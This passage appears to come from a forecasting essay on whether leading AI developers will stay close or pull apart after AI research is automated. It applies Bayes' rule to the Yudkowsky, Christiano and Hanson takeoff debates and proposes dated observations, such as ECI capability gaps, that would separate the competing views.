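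Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait, and two months is between a fifth and a third of their recent lag, though they might also slow down if they had less to copy. Lifland doubts the US lead is long enough for the slowdown that safety requires, and argues for an international agreement.

A long wait before using a new model for AI research could also let rivals use the model first, if the wait applied only to the developer. Under a 90-day wait, if a company released a model a month after finishing it, a foreign rival could buy access and use it for AI research two months before the developer could. This would not have happened with Mythos, because Anthropic used it internally for more than three months before releasing it, so the wait would have ended before the release.

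## How much present closeness should change a forecast

The leading developers stayed close in 2026 even as AI took on more of their research. That makes large gaps after full automation less likely, but perhaps only slightly, because many people who expect such gaps did not expect them this early. Present closeness is weak evidence against later gaps if developers would usually be close at this stage even when large gaps follow.

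Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move a forecast. For two hypotheses, A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

P(evidence | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence was equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### Three hypotheses

One idea of a runaway leader is an early leap, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in AI architecture and quickly leaves everyone else behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Robin Hanson's description of this scenario.

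Gaps could also open later, once AI does the research. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of public notes, describes progress that is gradual until AI is slightly below human level in general intelligence and then very fast. The page quotes a comment that gradual progress before that point is "perfectly consistent" with a fast takeoff after it.

The alternative to both is lasting closeness, in which rivals stay about as near to the leader after automation as they are now.

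Present closeness is strong evidence against an early leap. Several well-funded companies have been searching for big ideas for years, and when one of them found reasoning models, others had them within months. The best precedent for a leap was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that overturned human knowledge of Go in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, that nobody else could readily build one because Google had chips that others couldn't buy, DeepMind had expertise that others lacked, or both. Robin Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on Overcoming Bias, that one big gain should hardly change an estimate of how AI usually progresses, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change an estimate of how often they happen. A leap could still come next year, but each year without one makes a leap less likely.

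### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to later gaps and lasting closeness. Suppose also that the closeness seen so far had an 80% chance of occurring if later gaps are coming and a 95% chance if closeness will last. Later gaps get the lower figure because a strong enough feedback loop might have separated the companies already. The forecaster's belief in later gaps then falls from 50% to

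0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46%

A forecaster who also took an early leap seriously would learn more from present closeness, but mostly about how likely that leap is. The next table starts with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses and assumes a 10% chance of present closeness if the early-leap hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of present closeness | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
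| Early leap | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Later gaps | 33% | 80% | 43% |
| Lasting closeness | 33% | 95% | 51% |

In this case, present closeness should raise the forecast probability of later gaps, because it makes an early leap much less likely. Two people who see the same close race can therefore revise their forecasts of later gaps in opposite directions, depending on whether they had taken an early leap seriously.

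The forecaster at 46% might later learn that AI has made research several times faster at the leading companies, but that their leads in capability haven't grown. If the chance of this finding is 40% if gaps will open later and 80% if the closeness will last, the forecaster's probability of later gaps falls to about 30%. That change is roughly four times as large as the one from all the closeness so far.

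The finding has to be about capability, because a follower can stay two months behind while the gap in capability multiplies. If researchers found only that leads hadn't lengthened in calendar time, the chance of that finding might be 75% if the hypothesis is true and 80% if it is false, and belief in the hypothesis would fall from 46% to 44%.

The same few causes, such as copying and similar chip budgets, probably explain most of the 17 changes in the top model since February 2024, so the seventeenth adds very little evidence to the first few. It would also be a mistake to apply the ratio of 80 to 95 separately to each change, which would lower the probability of later gaps to 5%.

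### Whether a weak feedback loop comes first

The 80% in the example is too high if later gaps should already have begun to show. Paul Christiano made the best argument that they should. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the common-sense version of his argument, which is that before anyone builds a very useful thing, someone can usually build a slightly less useful one.

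In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were. He thought it would make no sense for AI to stay irrelevant until it could double its abilities every ten seconds. He imagined a system that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, followed perhaps by another doubling after six months and another three months after that.

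Christiano was arguing about the pace of progress, but his argument also applies to gaps between developers. If the loop strengthens gradually, a company with better research tools should pull ahead a little while the loop is still weak. Someone convinced of this might think that, if gaps are going to appear later, there is only a 50% chance that developers would be close now. Seeing that they are close would then lower that person's probability of later gaps from 50% to 34%.

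Christiano's predictions have been partly right so far. Coding assistants improved step by step, as he predicted, and METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is close to his first milestone, though it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could define such a milestone. He also suggested that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement for a month or so before it was great, but AI has now been speeding up research noticeably for most of a year.

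Still, 50% seems too low. The speed-ups of early 2026 were too small to change the gaps measurably, and OpenAI and Anthropic got the larger ones at about the same time. A gradual feedback loop at both companies would leave them close.

Christiano named conditions under which he would expect something more like Yudkowsky's view. One was a jump in AI research spending from a historical total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was people suddenly starting to use AI to speed up AI research after refusing to or being unable to. Nobody could then have learned from the weak loop, because it would never have run. The legal wait that Amodei proposes would delay only a few months of such gains, but a pause of several years that ended everywhere at once would be much closer to the sudden start Christiano described.

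### Whether advances are small and shared

Hanson's case for lasting closeness rests on how much innovation AI would need. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, how a single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. He compared such a project to a medieval blacksmith who hears that industry is coming and tries to forge it by himself. He thought that a system able to do many kinds of mental work would need thousands of good software modules, and that improving them all would take far more innovation than one project could produce. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

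He argues that better software may help people write better software, but that a project gains little on outsiders if the software helps them nearly as much as it helps insiders.

Hanson looked for evidence in citations, which have almost the same distribution in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He took this as a sign that machine learning progresses in the usual way, through many small advances, and said in the same Overcoming Bias post that an unusually uneven distribution could change his mind. He later acknowledged that if citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field, their distribution would look the same however uneven the advances were.

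When progress comes from many small advances, equally good companies stay close because luck averages out. Suppose two companies each find 100 equal improvements a year on average, independently of each other. Their yearly totals will typically differ by about 14. If each finds only one big improvement a year on average, their totals will differ in about seven years out of ten, and one will often have found something while the other found nothing. But averaging doesn't remove differences in ability. If one company's AI researchers work twice as fast, it will find about twice as many small improvements every year.

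Hanson's argument is much stronger against an early leap than against later gaps. Today's frontier developers aren't tiny, and they sell access to their models while keeping most of their methods private. In *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a small team can innovate in secret and that one innovation sometimes matters a lot, though he considers big ones rare. Automating research could leave advances small but lead developers to share them much less.

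Even an industry built on small advances can have a lasting leader. In chipmaking, an example Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, TSMC had an advantage that rivals couldn't match despite investing billions. Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose its large markup on AI chips as Google and others caught up. He had already lost a version of that bet over the previous year, when his other chip shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world.

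### Whether earlier trends are a guide at all

Yudkowsky replied to both men that a feedback loop can behave very differently on either side of a threshold. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads to k new ones on average. After 1,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 37% of its starting level if k is 0.999 and grows 2.7-fold if k is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first pile has almost none left and the second has 22,000 times as many as at the start. Someone who had watched only the first pile would have had no reason to expect the second one's growth.

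The comparison depends on how short the generations are. Neutrons go through thousands of generations in a moment. If AI took two weeks to produce a better AI, a year would contain 26 generations, and the results for the two values of k would differ by only about 5%. But if k were further above the threshold, at 1.2, growth over the same 26 generations would be more than a hundredfold. So barely crossing the threshold would do little to separate two AI companies, and a wide gap would need either a k well above the threshold or very short generations.

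Yudkowsky's other example was chimpanzees, which he estimated have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage and so will find the abilities behind such an effect early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought the example still proved that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability.

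Small advances also may not produce smooth progress if they have little effect until a threshold is reached. Another page on Issawiki describes a scenario in which many small insights do little for an AI until one of them works "like adding a missing gear". A commenter on Hanson's blog made the same point using the first atomic bomb, where the improvements leading up to it produced no explosion and then the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

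In *While I’ve written on this many times before*, Hanson draws on economic history, noting that when growth sped up in the past, large parts of the world sped up together and no tiny part destroyed the rest. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants that there is a trend but asks what rule of inference justifies continuing it. The objection is fair, because there have been only a handful of such speedups, and none involved workers that a company could copy onto new chips.

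A change in how AI research is done is a reason to give earlier trends less weight, but it isn't evidence that gaps will open. Automation could also make copying easier than ever, in which case earlier trends would make gaps seem more likely than they are. These arguments justify lowering the example's 80% somewhat, perhaps to 70%, which would put the probability of later gaps at 42%.

### What closeness is good evidence for

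Present closeness is better evidence about how large a later gap might be than about whether one will open. In 2023, when GPT-4 was a year ahead, a forecaster might have expected a one-year lead to last until automation. At ten times the recent pace of progress, a one-year lead would be a gap of 150 ECI points, and a two-month lead would be a gap of 25. A forecaster can therefore think a later gap is just as likely as before and still expect the gap between the top two companies to be a sixth as wide.

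The record also helps to show how strongly knowledge spreads between companies, although closeness alone can't separate spreading from parallel discovery. Raman and colleagues tried to separate them using users' ratings of AI models. They tested whether a developer's next model does better in a category, such as coding, when the best rival is stronger there, holding the developer's own previous score constant. It should if developers catch up mainly by copying the best rival. The estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.078, standard error 0.116), so developers seem to gain most where their own models are weak, however good the rival is. A modest benefit from strong rivals would still fit these data. The method also filters out any improvement that reaches every developer in the same quarter, so it would miss ideas that spread that quickly.

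The number of rivals matters because a leader pulls away from the field only if none of them keeps up. If each rival had an independent 30% chance of keeping up, the leader would have a 70% chance of pulling away from one rival and an 8% chance of pulling away from all seven if there were seven. The true chance with seven would be higher because the rivals' chances aren't independent, since a leader that withholds its model withholds it from all of them.

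New companies probably won't add to the number of frontier developers soon. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-funded newcomers will first have a frontier model, which it defines as roughly one of the five best. The earliest median date is April 2031, for Safe Superintelligence, and the latest is June 2039, for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. The ranges are very wide, and Safe Superintelligence's starts in November 2027.

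Closeness between models is weaker evidence about gaps in money and power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. According to a summary of the paper, DeepSeek's R1 could match American models without China matching American economic gains from AI.

### Two ways to misread the record

The close race today doesn't refute the hypothesis that gaps will open later, because that hypothesis always implied a close race while people did most of the research. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that nobody should claim credit for a worldview, or blame the opposing one, when both predicted the same thing. By the same rule, people who expect later gaps shouldn't claim credit for foreseeing the present closeness.

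Rankings can also be mistaken for evidence about future gaps. In January 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* predicted that Anthropic would be first at the end of the year because it would have the best feedback loop between AI and research. If Anthropic finishes narrowly first or narrowly second, either result will be consistent with developers later pulling apart or staying close, because someone has to be first even in a close race.

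The opposite mistake is to protect the hypothesis by always postponing its test. Some tasks in AI research will be done by humans for a long time, so after every year without a gap, someone can say that the decisive task hasn't been automated yet. *New report*, Yudkowsky's summary of his 2013 paper, lists the minimum conditions for starting an intelligence explosion as a "great open uncertainty", which makes the test easy to postpone. Yudkowsky once asked what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Christiano complained that a bet on Yudkowsky's view couldn't pay out before the end of the world either.

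Waiting for certainty is also risky because institutions respond slowly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that they already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster AI progress won't necessarily make them quicker. A test that produced results only in the last few months of an intelligence explosion would be too late for them.

Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by writing down their probabilities before the evidence arrives. Someone who says that continued closeness is 80% likely if gaps will open later has left only a 20% chance of a visible gap. If a visible gap then appears, it will support the hypothesis of later gaps less than it would have if the forecaster had put that chance at 50%.

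### Observations that would separate the views

If AI did a larger share of research, that wouldn't show whether gaps will open later or developers will stay close, because it is compatible with both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. It would be useful to compare companies whose research AI differs, or to look at capability gaps after research has become much faster.

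The thresholds below are judgments. They use the ECI, rescored on the date of the check.

| Observation | Would favour later gaps | Would favour lasting closeness | Check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's distance behind the leader | More than 10 points | Less than 5 points | 1 September 2027 |
| First Chinese model to pass the best US model of November 2026 | None yet | Released by 31 August 2027 | 30 November 2027 |
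| Gap between the best two companies, if research has become four times as fast | At least 10 points for six months | Less than 5 points all year | 31 December 2027 |
| Change in the gap when one company has had clearly better research AI for six months | Grows by 5 points or more | Grows by less than 2 points | 31 December 2027 |
| Gap one year after a frontier developer fully automates its research | At least 20 points | Less than 5 points | March 2029 |

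Google is a good test because it has about as much compute as OpenAI but had weaker research tools in 2026. It was 5.4 points behind in late summer. If it stayed the same number of months behind while everyone progressed twice as fast, it would be almost 11 points behind. The Chinese comparison is harder to interpret because the new limits on renting chips abroad could cause a delay unrelated to automation.

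The threshold for the best two companies is 10 points because that is what a two-month lead is worth at four times the old pace. On Christiano's imagined schedule, counted from METR's October estimate, research would reach that pace in April 2027 and eight times the old pace in July. If research is still only twice as fast at the end of 2027, a two-month lead will be worth five points and the test will have no clear result.

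Seeing a gap open would be much stronger evidence than not seeing one. Suppose a 10-point gap has a 40% chance of appearing if developers will grow apart after AI research is automated, and a 5% chance if they will stay close. Seeing that gap would raise the probability of later gaps from 46% to 87%, while not seeing it would lower the probability only to 35%.

Outsiders can check the first three observations with published scores, provided the companies release their best models. The fourth needs information from inside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the developers. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that an outside assessor can get some of this data, but comparing companies would require similar visits to at least two of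 them in the same period.

The last check assumes that OpenAI meets its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Others expect similar timing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) interprets a July letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees as claiming that their companies are close to full automation. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) suggested in May that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a small demonstration. That wouldn't count as the start of automation here, because the hypothesis concerns the frontier.

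An earlier milestone would be AI that outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI had reached that milestone, so they still thought such a speed-up unlikely. If full automation hasn't arrived by March 2028, the last check will have to be postponed, but the other dates in the table should stay the same.
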